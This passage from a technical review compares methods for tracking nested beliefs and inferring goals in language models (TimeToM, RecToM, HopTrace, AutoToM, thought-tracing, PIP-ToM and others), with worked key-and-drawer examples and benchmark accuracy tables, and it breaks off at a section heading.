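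*Mind Your Theory* (2024) similarly attributes HiToM's difficulty mainly to complex reasoning. The researchers proposed asking models to identify the order of a question. They argue that a model that can do this but still gets the question wrong has recognised the need to reason about minds and failed at a later step. But a model can find the order by counting the verbs in the question, without understanding who saw what.

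Comparing certified questions with controls is more informative, because both concern the same story and place similar demands on memory. At fourth order, people answered 41.7% of the controls correctly but only 6.7% of the certified questions. Much of the difficulty therefore came from keeping the perspectives apart. But people always answered the controls second, so practice may have helped. The comparison is also uninformative when both kinds of question are too hard, as they were for people at fifth order and for most of the frontier models at fourth.

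A test that people fail can still be useful for checking a belief tracker, because each question has a definite answer that follows from who observed what. For an assistant that works with people, though, the first two orders matter most. It regularly needs to know what a colleague believes, or what one colleague thinks another has been told. Without extended thinking, the four models averaged only 73.5% on first-order questions and 44.6% on second-order questions.

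## Methods that compute nested beliefs

A scaffold can remove the nesting from a question by turning "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the key is?" into "Where is the key?" and answering from the right part of its record. SymbolicToM does this with belief graphs, but it keeps a single list of witnesses per event, so it cannot represent a case where Ben sees Ana but Ana doesn't see him. TimeToM, RecToM and HopTrace each find the right part of the record in a different way. Version B, in which Ben secretly watches Ana move the key to the box, is a good test of all three because Ana still thinks Ben believes the key is in the drawer.

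### TimeToM: the moments two people share

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the model number the sentences of a story, so that each event has a time, and then list the events each character is aware of. For a first-order question, the model removes entries about characters entering or leaving and answers from the rest. For a nested question, it first answers from the outermost character's full list, then reconsiders using a hint from a step called the belief solver.

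The solver assumes that Ana can learn what Ben believes only at moments they both perceive. It therefore keeps the times that appear on both lists:

shared(Ana, Ben) = T(Ana) ∩ T(Ben)

The nested question then becomes a first-order question about where Ben thought the key was during the shared times. In version A, Ben perceives nothing after he leaves, so the shared times end before the move and the solver correctly answers "drawer".

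In version B, Ben also perceives the move, so it is on both lists and the solver answers "box". This is wrong because Ana doesn't know that Ben perceived the move. The model might leave the move off Ben's list, since the prompt includes a rule that people who leave a place are unaware of what happens there. The solver would then be right about what Ana thinks Ben believes, but the model would be wrong about what Ben himself believes. The intersection of the lists is the same whether the question is about Ana's view of Ben or Ben's view of Ana, but in version B, Ben knows what Ana saw and she doesn't know what he saw.

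The hint could also lead GPT-4 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On ToMi's higher-order questions, GPT-4's first answers were 79% correct, the solver's were 96% correct, and GPT-4's final answers were 95% correct, so GPT-4 mostly adopted the solver's answers. This improved accuracy on ToMi, where people in the same room see each other, but it would reduce accuracy on stories like version B.

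### RecToM: one perspective inside another

RecToM, the method in *Mind the Perspective*, constructs Ana's view of the story and then constructs Ben's view from inside hers. It adapts a model from epistemic planning, a field that plans actions around what agents know and believe. Hu, Li and Xu (2024), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, summarise that model's two intuitions: people believe what they see, and they keep believing what they saw before unless they see evidence against it. RecToM works as follows:

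1. The language model turns each sentence into facts that start or stop being true. It also separates events that change the world, such as moving a key, from those that can change only beliefs, such as a private remark.
2. A program adds and removes these facts to produce the state of the world after each event.
3. The language model marks which states and events the outermost person could observe. That person's perspective keeps the observed states. Elsewhere, their previous state carries over, and only events they observed can change it.
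4. The system repeats step 3 for the next person in the question, starting from the perspective it has just constructed instead of the original story.
5. The language model answers the plain question, "Where is the key?", from the final state of the last perspective.

For version B, suppose the record treats Ben's look through the window like a private message, as a separate event that only he can observe.

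| Event | World | Ana's perspective | Ben's perspective inside Ana's | Ben's own perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana puts the key in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 2. Ben leaves | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| 3. Ana moves the key | Box | Box | Drawer | Drawer |
| 4. Ben sees the key in the box | Box | Box | Drawer | Box |

Ana's perspective leaves out the fourth event, so nothing in it can update Ben's belief, and RecToM correctly answers "drawer".

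RecToM would give the wrong answer if the record instead gave Ben's location as "at the window" and counted the window as a place from which he could see the room. RecToM keeps or discards each state as a whole. Because Ana is in the room, her perspective would keep the state after the move, including Ben's position at the window. In her perspective, Ben would then see the move too, and the answer would be "box". The planning model avoids this problem because its observation function can return part of a state, such as giving Ana the key's location without Ben's.

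*Mind the Perspective* includes a proof that beliefs constructed this way satisfy KD45, a standard logic of belief. Applied to Ben, its four principles are:

- **K:** If he believes that the box is empty whenever the key is in the drawer, and believes the key is in the drawer, he believes the box is empty.
- **D:** He never believes both a statement and its negation.
- **4:** If he believes something, he believes that he believes it.
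- **5:** If he doesn't believe something, he believes that he doesn't.

The first two hold because Ben's perspective is a consistent set of facts. The other two hold because constructing Ben's perspective from within his own perspective produces the same perspective. Logics of knowledge typically add the principle that what is known is true, an example used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). KD45 omits this principle, so Ben's beliefs can be false.

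The proof guarantees that a perspective is coherent, but not that it is correct. In one BigToM story, a branch falls from a tree without Leonardo noticing. The model marked the event as one he observed, so the resulting perspective was wrong even though it was coherent. The proof also assumes that the construction is a fixed function, whereas a language model might classify the same observation differently the second time.

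As another consequence, nobody in the proof is ever undecided, because the proof treats any fact missing from a perspective as false. Ben either believes the key is in the box or believes it isn't. The planning model has a third truth value, "unknown", for cases where a person has too little information.

### RecToM's results and a rerun

*Mind the Perspective* compares RecToM with three other methods on 400 HiToM questions, from zero to fourth order. These are the percentages correct:

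| Backbone | Chain-of-thought | SimToM | TimeToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 | 89.75 | 90.25 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 | 91.25 | 87.75 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.5 | 90.75 | 85.25 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0 | 83.75 | 70.25 | 99.5 |

The paper does not explain how it selected the questions, which matters because many of HiToM's labels conflict. But all four methods were tested on the same questions, so RecToM's lead is better supported than its 100% score. TimeToM scored below chain-of-thought with three of the four backbones, so the advantage it had over plain prompting with older models has not held reliably with newer ones.

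RecToM's gain comes more from the written states than from the program that updates them. Replacing the states with lists of observed events lowered accuracy on HiToM by 4 to 11 points. Having the language model update the states instead of the program lowered it by at most 1.5 points, and not at all with GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5.

You et al. later ran RecToM on HiToM as a baseline for HopTrace. With Gemini 3 Flash, the only backbone used in both studies, RecToM scored 67.5%, compared with 98.5% in the earlier study. Chain-of-thought also fell, from 92.25% to 70.6%, so much of the drop probably came from differences that affected every method, such as the choice of labels and the absence of extended thinking in the rerun. But RecToM fell about 9 points more than chain-of-thought, and TimeToM fell by 42 points. RecToM and TimeToM both use prompts with task-specific rules about who can observe what,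 so small changes to those prompts could hurt them more. The rerun scores may therefore understate what these two methods can do.

### HopTrace: one set of records and a search

HopTrace calls the language model once per story to write a list of records. Each record contains a value (such as "box"), the people whose own belief changed to that value, and a structure showing who knew about whose access to the information. The records for version B are:

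| Record | Value | Whose own belief changed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawer | Ana, Ben | {Ana, Ben} |
| 2 | Box | Ana, Ben | {Ben} → {Ana} |

Everyone inside a pair of braces had access to the information and knew that the others did too. The arrow means that Ben saw what Ana had access to, but Ana didn't see that he did. Another symbol marks people who others wrongly believe received the information. For example, Ben would have this mark if Ana left him a note that he never read.

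A program then answers questions from the records. It looks for records that support each prefix of the question ("Ana", then "Ana, Ben"). A record supports a single name if that person's own belief changed. It supports a longer chain if the first person is in the outermost group and each later person is in the same group as the one before, or in the next group along an arrow. The algorithm is:

```
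Input: records in time order, names q1 ... qk, topic x
For j = 1 to k:
    prefix = q1 ... qj
    Go through the records about x, latest first
    s(j) = the first record found that supports the prefix
Answer = the value in record s(k)
```

Asked what Ana believes, the program stops at record 2 and answers "box". Asked what Ana thinks Ben believes, it rejects record 2 because Ana is not in that record's outermost group, then goes back to record 1 and answers "drawer". Asked what Ben thinks Ana believes, it answers "box" because record 2 supports that chain.

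Only the last search determines the answer. The earlier ones produce a trace that a person can check, and the number of different records in the trace is the question's effective order. Applying the three methods' rules to version B by hand gives these answers, assuming that TimeToM lists the move among the events Ben perceived and RecToM records his look through the window as an event:

| Question | Correct | TimeToM | RecToM | HopTrace |
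|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does Ben believe? | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| What does Ana think Ben believes? | Drawer | Box | Drawer | Drawer |
| What does Ben think Ana believes? | Box | Box | Box | Box |

### Results on HopToM

You and your colleagues compared the methods on HopToM's 500 certified story questions, in which every layer of belief depends on a different event. The table gives accuracy (%) without extended thinking, averaged over four backbone models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

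| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| HopTrace's lead over the best alternative | 1.5 | −0.5 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 38.5 | 21.3 |

HopTrace has almost no advantage on first- and second-order questions, which are the kinds an assistant needs to answer most often. Nearly all of its lead comes from questions of third order or higher.

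Its accuracy is also higher at fifth order than at second. The program handles extra nesting without error, so a deeper question is harder only if the record needed to answer it is harder to write. In HopToM, the deepest belief usually depends on an early event, and early events may be easier to encode because fewer people have left, hidden or been deceived by then.

HopTrace's lead over chain-of-thought is smaller on the whole benchmark, which also includes dialogues and control questions. Across all 1,800 questions, HopTrace averaged 71.7% and chain-of-thought 55.5%. On the story controls alone, HopTrace scored 67% to 68%, lower than on the certified questions.

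Extended thinking further narrows the gap between HopTrace and direct questions but does not close it. When the models could use thinking to write their records, HopTrace reached 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, compared with 60.5% and 57.9% for direct questions. Its fourth-order lead was 23 points, down from about 50 without thinking, although the direct-question score without thinking also includes the dialogues.

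HopTrace is much cheaper than the other two scaffolds:

| Method | Model calls per story | Tokens per story | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopTrace | 1 | 4,235 | 9 |
| TimeToM | 34.1 | 86,259 | 5 |
| RecToM | 32.4 | 164,641 | 5 |

HopTrace took between 4 and 217 seconds per story, depending on the backbone, and the other two took between 268 and 1,258. It saves most of this time by reusing one set of records for every question. RecToM could also reuse some of its work, such as the states it extracts from a story, and *Mind the Perspective* proposes this as future work. That paper also reports that RecToM used 6,600 to 9,400 tokens per question on HiToM, compared with roughly 33,000 in You and colleagues' runs. Plain chain-of-thought used about 600 to 1,100, so for a single question about a story it may still use fewer tokens than HopTrace.

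### What HopTrace's advantage depends on

In three ablations, You and colleagues changed one part of HopTrace at a time and retested it on all 900 story questions:

| Change | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A flat set of people replaces the ordered groups | 23.5 |
| A chain of first-order lookups replaces the separate search for each prefix | 39.9 |
| The language model applies the rules instead of a program | 20.4 |

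The first change gives HopTrace the same weakness as SymbolicToM. With a flat set, record 2 in version B would contain Ana and Ben but not the fact that Ana was unaware of Ben, so the program would answer "box".

The second change is the most harmful. The altered method works backward in time through each person's own beliefs. For example, it might find when Ana last changed her mind and then look back from that point for Ben's belief, without ever checking whether Ana knew about the event that gave Ben his belief.

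The third change affected some models much more than others. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 applied the rules themselves almost as well as the program did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 29.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 34.4%. For the two stronger models, most of the benefit comes from the format of the records and the rule for searching them, and little comes from running that rule as code. This is consistent with RecToM's ablation, where GPT-5.4 did no worse when it updated the states itself.

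HopTrace's remaining errors come from the records. On 90 questions, nine for each of HopToM's ten belief structures, accuracy was 73.1% with records written by the models and 100% with correct records. HopTrace therefore still depends on the quality of the backbone model. On the full benchmark, it raised Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 33.2% to 67.7%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen's records often omitted one-sided observations, such as Ben's at the window, and cases where someone wrongly assumed that another person had seen something.

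### Does HopTrace define its own correct answers?

HopTrace's program applies the same support rule that You and colleagues used to determine HopToM's correct answers, so its 100% score when given correct records is unsurprising. The score confirms that the program works and that HopTrace's errors come from the records, but it is not evidence that the rule is right.

The 76.6% result is less circular because the model still has to extract the records from ordinary prose, but HopTrace may have an unfair advantage. To write records in its notation, a model needs to know the notation's conventions about who counts as aware of what, and the answer key follows the same conventions. Knowing them could steer the model towards the official answer when a story is ambiguous. A chain-of-thought prompt doesn't need the notation, so it may not supply these conventions.

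This is probably not the main explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2% on the multiple-choice version without records or a solver. It must be possible to work out most of the official answers from the stories without HopTrace's notation. The result also weakens the case for HopTrace, which scored 76.8% with Claude on the same questions in free text. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because options make a question easier, but Claude can evidently do much better without a scaffold than its chain-of-thought score of 59.6% suggests.

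Having people answer the questions with the text in front of them would be a more direct check. The participants in You and colleagues' study did not have the text. The researchers verified each certified question by hand, but against supporting records that depend on the same rule.

HiToM provides a partly independent test because He and colleagues generated its answers with their own code. HopTrace had the highest score there with every backbone, although the benchmark's conflicting labels may have limited all the methods:

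| Backbone | HopTrace (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9 | 80.0 |

HopTrace's approach therefore works on HiToM, a benchmark that HopTrace's designers didn't build, but it leads by only about 2 points with the two stronger models. Hardly any of HiToM's fourth-order questions depend on four separate events, so these results can't confirm HopTrace's large gains on HopToM's fourth- and fifth-order questions.

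### Doubt, trust and things that change unseen

HopTrace works with discrete beliefs. Each record contains a single value, and a person either holds that belief or doesn't. You et al. leave uncertainty, graded trust and beliefs inferred from indirect cues for future work.

If Ana sees the curtain move in version B, she may suspect that Ben is watching. HopTrace can record that she knows he saw the key being moved or that she doesn't, but not that she thinks it is likely. It can also give a definite answer when the story doesn't determine one. When asked where Ben thinks Ana thinks he believes the key is, it skips record 2 and answers "drawer". This assumes that Ben knows he went unnoticed, which the story doesn't specify.

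HiToM doesn't test degrees of trust either. In one of its stories, five people leave a workshop one after another, and Aiden, who left fourth, publicly claims that a pear is in a blue drawer. Under He and colleagues' rules, the three who left before him believe him. Isabella, who left last, doesn't, but Aiden thinks she does. These rules produce false beliefs about other people's beliefs, but every listener either fully accepts a claim or ignores it, whereas in an ordinary conversation a listener may half-believe a colleague who is often mistaken.

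Beliefs can also change without any new observation. RecToM and HopTrace both keep a belief until an event revises it. This works for a key in a drawer but not for a pedestrian who steps behind a truck, because a driver will expect the pedestrian to keep moving. Hu and colleagues extend the planning model to such cases by predicting values from past observations. If someone sees a quantity at 1, misses the next reading, sees it at 3 and misses the one after that, a linear rule fills in 2 and 4. The developer has to supply the rule for each kind of change, which is feasible for a falling ball but much harder for what a colleague will probably have heard by a given time.

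## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

RecToM and HopTrace need a story that makes clear who observed what. In practice, people seldom say what they saw or what they are looking for, so an assistant has to infer both from what they do. Inverse planning does this by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions.

### Reasoning backwards from an action

The forward model runs from the state of the world (s), through what a person observes, to their belief (b), which combines with a goal (g) to make some actions (a) more likely than others. After a single action, the probability of each combination of goal and belief is

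P(g, b | s, a) ∝ P(a | g, b) × P(b | s) × P(g)

P(a | g, b) is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act this way. P(b | s) is the probability that the person holds the belief, given the state of the world and how much of it they could observe. P(g) is the probability of the goal before we see any action. The sign ∝ means we calculate the product for every combination of goal and belief, then divide each result by the total. For a series of actions, we update the belief after each step and multiply by the probability of the next action.

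Suppose Ben comes back into the room and opens the drawer first. We don't know whether he saw Ana move the key to the box, or whether he came for the key at all. The numbers in this example are invented. Before he acts, we assume a 60% chance that he wants the key and an independent 50% chance that he believes it is in the drawer.

| Ben wants | Ben believes the key is in | Probability before | Chance of opening the drawer first | Product | Probability after |
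|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key | Drawer | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 54% |
| The key | Box | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 6% |
| Something else | Drawer | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Something else | Box | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 20% |

The chance that Ben wants the key and believes it is in the drawer rises from 30% to 54%. The chance that he believes it is there, whatever he wants, rises from 50% to 74%. But the chance that he wants the key stays at 60%, because with these numbers, people who want something else are as likely to open the drawer first as people who want the key.

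Ben sees no key in the drawer, closes it and opens the box. Someone who wanted the key would now try the box, so we give this action a probability of 0.9. Someone who wanted something else may already have found it, so for them we give the action a probability of 0.3. These probabilities raise the chance that Ben wants the key to 82%.

The answer depends on the probabilities we put in, and the published methods differ mainly in where they get them.

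### Two benchmarks for reading behaviour

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill with 134 videos of a simulated person searching an apartment for an object. Text describes the rooms and the person's actions. Half of the 600 two-option questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goals.

In one example, Mary opens a cabinet containing a bag of chips and closes it without taking the chips, so she is probably looking for something else. People answered 83% of such questions correctly, but GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model for images and text, got only 4% right. It nearly always chose the object the person had just seen and left behind.

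GPT-4V's errors about beliefs look like perspective leakage. Someone about to open a container to find an object presumably expects it to be inside. GPT-4V answered 94% of questions about such beliefs correctly when the object was inside and 13% when it was not. Overall, GPT-4V scored 44.0% and people scored 93.0%.

Tracking what someone has seen does not reveal what they want. On the text-only version, SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62% to 78% on beliefs and from 34% to 48% on goals, but it got every question like Mary's wrong.

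*MuMA-ToM*, a benchmark by Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), covers interactions between two people who may help or hinder each other. It has 225 interactions and 900 three-option questions about what someone believes, whether they mean to help, and what they think the other person wants. In one interaction, Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet to find a magazine, but it isn't there. She may have misled him on purpose or made an honest mistake, so the question specifies that she knows what is in the cabinet, which means she is hindering him. All the questions specify some mental states because the behaviour alone would fit several combinations of them. People scored 93.5%, and the best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%.

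### Hand-built models: BIP-ALM and LIMP

Jin and colleagues also built an inverse-planning method, BIP-ALM. They specified its model by hand, so that a goal is always an object and a belief is a list of places where the object might be. BIP-ALM works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 turns the text into statements such as "In(apple, fridge)", a vision module does the same for the video, and a program merges the results.
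2. GPT-4 turns each answer option into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief.
3. A program updates the person's belief from what they could see at each step.
4. A small language model estimates how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the higher overall probability wins.

BIP-ALM scored 76.7% with Llama 2 7B as the small model, which Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned on behaviour from the same simulator. Even without fine-tuning, BIP-ALM with small models did better than GPT-4 alone. BIP-ALM made mistakes when the video left out part of the scene, when the answer depended on which way someone was walking, and when the language model misjudged how likely an action was.

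The test suits the method because a program generated the behaviour from known goals and beliefs, and inverse planning assumes that people act this way. As a check, Jin and colleagues had three people steer characters through two new apartments, and report that BIP-ALM also worked on the behaviour these people produced.

Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP, uses ordinary language instead of symbols and needs no fine-tuning. Each hypothesis covers what a person believes about the world, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each action and remark would be if that hypothesis were true. LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, compared with 55.3% without inverse planning. GPT-4o alone scored 53.2%, even when given a correct list of the actions.

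Shi and colleagues' explanation is that language models are better at reasoning from goals and beliefs to actions than in the reverse direction. For example, a model can more easily write a lie for someone who wants to mislead than judge whether a given remark was a lie. Inverse planning requires the model to reason only in the first direction. LIMP's main errors came from its vision model, which sometimes reported actions that had not happened, such as taking something from a fridge.

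Neither method transfers well to the other's benchmark. BIP-ALM scored 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, where guessing would give 33.3%. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists LIMP at 55.3% on MMToM-QA, where guessing would give 50%. Both methods also take their hypotheses from the answer options, which an assistant watching a colleague would not have. A survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that researchers had tested the methods only on multiple-choice questions.

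### AutoToM: a language model builds the model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated the design. For each question, a language model extracts the events and proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer it, such as an observation, a belief or a goal. It then suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that the formula needs. AutoToM rates the resulting model by its utility:

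U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. n is the number of hidden variables. If U is below −0.693, AutoToM tries adding each missing variable and keeps the best one only if the gain in certainty exceeds the penalty of 0.02. If U is still too low, it includes an earlier step of the story and repeats the process.

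In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM first models only her observation and belief, and gives each answer a probability of 0.50, so U is −0.733. It then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action. Kavya would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97, and U rises to −0.195.

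AutoToM's threshold for accepting an answer is low for two-option questions. With two hidden variables, it accepts an answer once its probability reaches about 64%, even if considering an earlier event would have changed the result. This seems to do little harm on the benchmarks, since using every step of each story lowered average accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

The table compares AutoToM with its backbone, GPT-4o, on five benchmarks. The HiToM questions are from its shortest stories.

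| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone (%) | AutoToM (%) | AutoToM's model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 32 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 14 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 | 31 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 35 |
| HiToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 36 |

The gain was largest on MMToM-QA, where the answer depends most on interpreting actions. Hand-specified models averaged 82.7%, only about 2 points more than the automatic ones. But AutoToM used about 30 calls and 11,300 tokens per question, and GPT-4o did not have the same amount of computation in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues report three kinds of error: irrelevant hypotheses, poor probability estimates when hypotheses are similar, and failure to add a relevant variable.

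AutoToM gets every probability from the language model, so with a weak model it can be less accurate than asking the model directly. Liao and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. Compared with asking directly, AutoToM lowered accuracy from 48% to 38% on MuMA-ToM and from 53% to 39% on HiToM, where it used 225,000 tokens per question. It raised accuracy from 58% to 65% on MMToM-QA.

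Two other projects use training to address these limits. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) trains small models on household behaviour and uses them to guide larger models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMToM-QA rose with the size of the larger model.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small model to do inverse planning in a single pass. The model writes several hypotheses about a person's mental state (m) and gives each a probability q(m). Its reward is

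reward = Σ q(m) × log[P(actions | m) × P(m)] + H(q)

A planner or another language model estimates how likely the observed actions are under each hypothesis, so training needs no labels for what people really think. The entropy term H(q) discourages the model from settling on one hypothesis too early. In a grid world and a simulated household, the trained models were faster and more accurate than methods that do the inference at test time.

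### Thought-tracing: weighted hypotheses in words

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), introduced thought-tracing, which needs neither a fixed set of variables nor answer options. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that tracks several possible explanations as evidence arrives. The language model does nearly all the work:

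1. It divides the story into states and the person's actions, and notes what the person perceived at each point.
2. It writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts.
3. At each step, it extends every hypothesis. After each action, it rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis, on a six-point scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". These ratings become the weights.
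4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, a program copies those and drops the rest. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them.
5. It summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step. The summaries go into the prompt alongside the story when the model answers a question.

On a reworded version of ToMi, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, while chain-of-thought raised it to 67.0%. On FANToM's strict score, thought-tracing reached 41.5% and chain-of-thought 40.7%, but using both together raised the score to 54.7%.

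These gains came mostly from the notes on perception. Without the notes, GPT-4o's score fell by 16 points on ToMi and 17 on FANToM. Giving every hypothesis the same weight lowered its score by only 4 points on ToMi and not at all on FANToM. Weighting mattered more on MMToM-QA, where removing it lowered GPT-4o's score by 4 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 9.

On MMToM-QA, thought-tracing helped with beliefs but not with goals. When Kim and colleagues used it without chain-of-thought, accuracy on goal questions fell in all four models they tested:

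| Model | Beliefs: before (%) | Beliefs: after (%) | Goals: before (%) | Goals: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0 | 59.8 | 42.9 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.5 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.0 | 60.8 | 32.7 | 29.6 |

Kim and colleagues found that this was likely because the models tended to assume a person wanted an object they repeatedly came across during a search, even though the person kept leaving it behind. Weighting cannot correct this if all four hypotheses contain the same mistake.

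Adding chain-of-thought to thought-tracing brought GPT-4o's overall score to 69.0%. The paper reports 56.0% for chain-of-thought alone, but that row must contain an error, because its scores for beliefs (82.3%) and goals (56.1%) are both higher than the overall score. Those two scores average 69.2%, so if they are right, thought-tracing made almost no difference for GPT-4o on this benchmark. OpenAI's o1 scored 76.5% without any scaffold.

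### Goals are harder than beliefs

Liao and colleagues' own method, PIP-ToM, combines inverse planning with a record of what each person saw, heard, said and did. It raises the relevant probability if an item in the record supports a hypothesis, lowers it if an item contradicts the hypothesis, and leaves it unchanged if evidence is missing. Finding a cabinet empty therefore counts against the hypothesis that the person believes the object is inside, but never having opened the cabinet does not.

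The table shows the accuracies (%) that Liao and colleagues list.

| Method | Backbone | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | GPT-4o | 55.7 | 32.3 | 63.6 |
| SimToM | GPT-4o | 75.7 | 26.3 | 47.6 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
| Direct question | GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.5 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 |
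| People | – | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

GPT-5.4 needs little help with the belief questions in MMToM-QA, but when asked directly about a goal, it is right only half the time, no better than guessing. The scores also depend on the setup. AutoToM scores 83.0% overall on MMToM-QA here but 75.5% in its own paper, with the same backbone. Qian and colleagues measured 48.7% for GPT-5.4 on the text-only version, compared with 73.8% here.

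Both parts of PIP-ToM contribute to its result on goals. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 76.0% without the separate records and to 70.5% without the adjustments. Some of the gain may come from hand-written rules, because the adjustments use code that depends on the type of task.

Inverse planning alone does not prevent perspective leakage. Liao and colleagues adapted 50 HiToM stories in which a person sees an object in one place and someone then moves it, with or without that person seeing. With GPT-4o as the backbone, AutoToM answered 57.5% of the belief questions correctly, about the same as GPT-4o alone (57.0%). PIP-ToM scored 98.5%. Without its separate records, PIP-ToM answered every question correctly when the person saw the move, but only 22% when the person did not. All 78 errors gave the object's real location.

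If the person's actions after the move don't reveal their belief, the answer depends on P(b | s), so the system must correctly work out what the person observed. PIP-ToM takes this information from labels in the event log, so its near-perfect score is stronger evidence that a correct record helps than that PIP-ToM can produce one.

### Do these methods reconstruct a mind?

Qian and colleagues criticise many earlier methods, including thought-tracing and AutoToM, as complex pipelines that "model behavior indirectly" without explicitly reconstructing the person's mental state. These methods do start from behaviour, but most of them also represent mental states explicitly:

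| Method | What it represents | Does the criticism fit? |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | A goal and a list of possible locations, updated at each step | No |
| LIMP | A belief, a social goal and a belief about the other person's goal | Only for beliefs about beliefs, which it leaves implicit |
| AutoToM | Whichever mental variables the question seems to need | Partly, since it may leave out beliefs or earlier steps |
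| Thought-tracing | Written hypotheses about a person's thoughts at each step | Mostly not, though the final answer also draws on the full story |

The criticism fits *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) better. In this system for multiplayer games, a language model proposes hypotheses about another player's strategy and scores them by how well they predict that player's behaviour. A strategy such as "usually collects the red items" can predict what someone will do without specifying what they have seen or believe. Such a description may be enough to win a game, but an assistant would not learn from it that a colleague has missed a message.

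UserHarness, Qian and colleagues' method, scores higher than AutoToM across five benchmarks. But the two methods differ in much more than whether they represent beliefs, so the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to that difference alone.

### Inferring beliefs from what people say

Speaking is also an action, so a listener can infer what a speaker believes from the words they choose. If Ana says "Ben doesn't know that the key is in the box", we infer that she believes it is there. Linguists call this projection, meaning that the speaker seems committed to the embedded claim even though the sentence is negative. If Ana says "Ben doesn't think the key is in the box", her own belief is less clear.

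*Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compares how well language models and a Rational Speech Act model predict people's judgements about such sentences. This kind of model applies inverse planning to language. It begins with an imaginary listener who takes every sentence literally. A speaker then chooses a sentence by weighing how informative it would be to that listener against the effort of saying it. Finally, the model works backwards from the chosen sentence to the belief that would have made the speaker choose it. In the version on Pan and Bergen's poster, *A comparison between Large Language Models and Bayesian probabilistic models*, the speaker can use "know" or "think", each with a claim or its negation, or make a bare statement. A sentence is appropriate if the strength of the speaker's belief passes a threshold.

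Some language models responded to the same factors as people did, but the Rational Speech Act model explained more of the variation in people's answers. Pan and Bergen conclude that explicit representations of belief might be necessary for such human-like inferences. The result is better evidence that these representations are useful than that they are necessary. Researchers designed the Rational Speech Act model for this type of inference, while the language models are general-purpose. A future language model could also match people's judgements without storing beliefs separately. The study measures agreement with human judgements, which vary from person to person, whereas MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM count correct answers. An assistant has to judge both how strongly a remark suggests a belief and which belief is most likely.

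## One system for the whole loop, tested against its rivals

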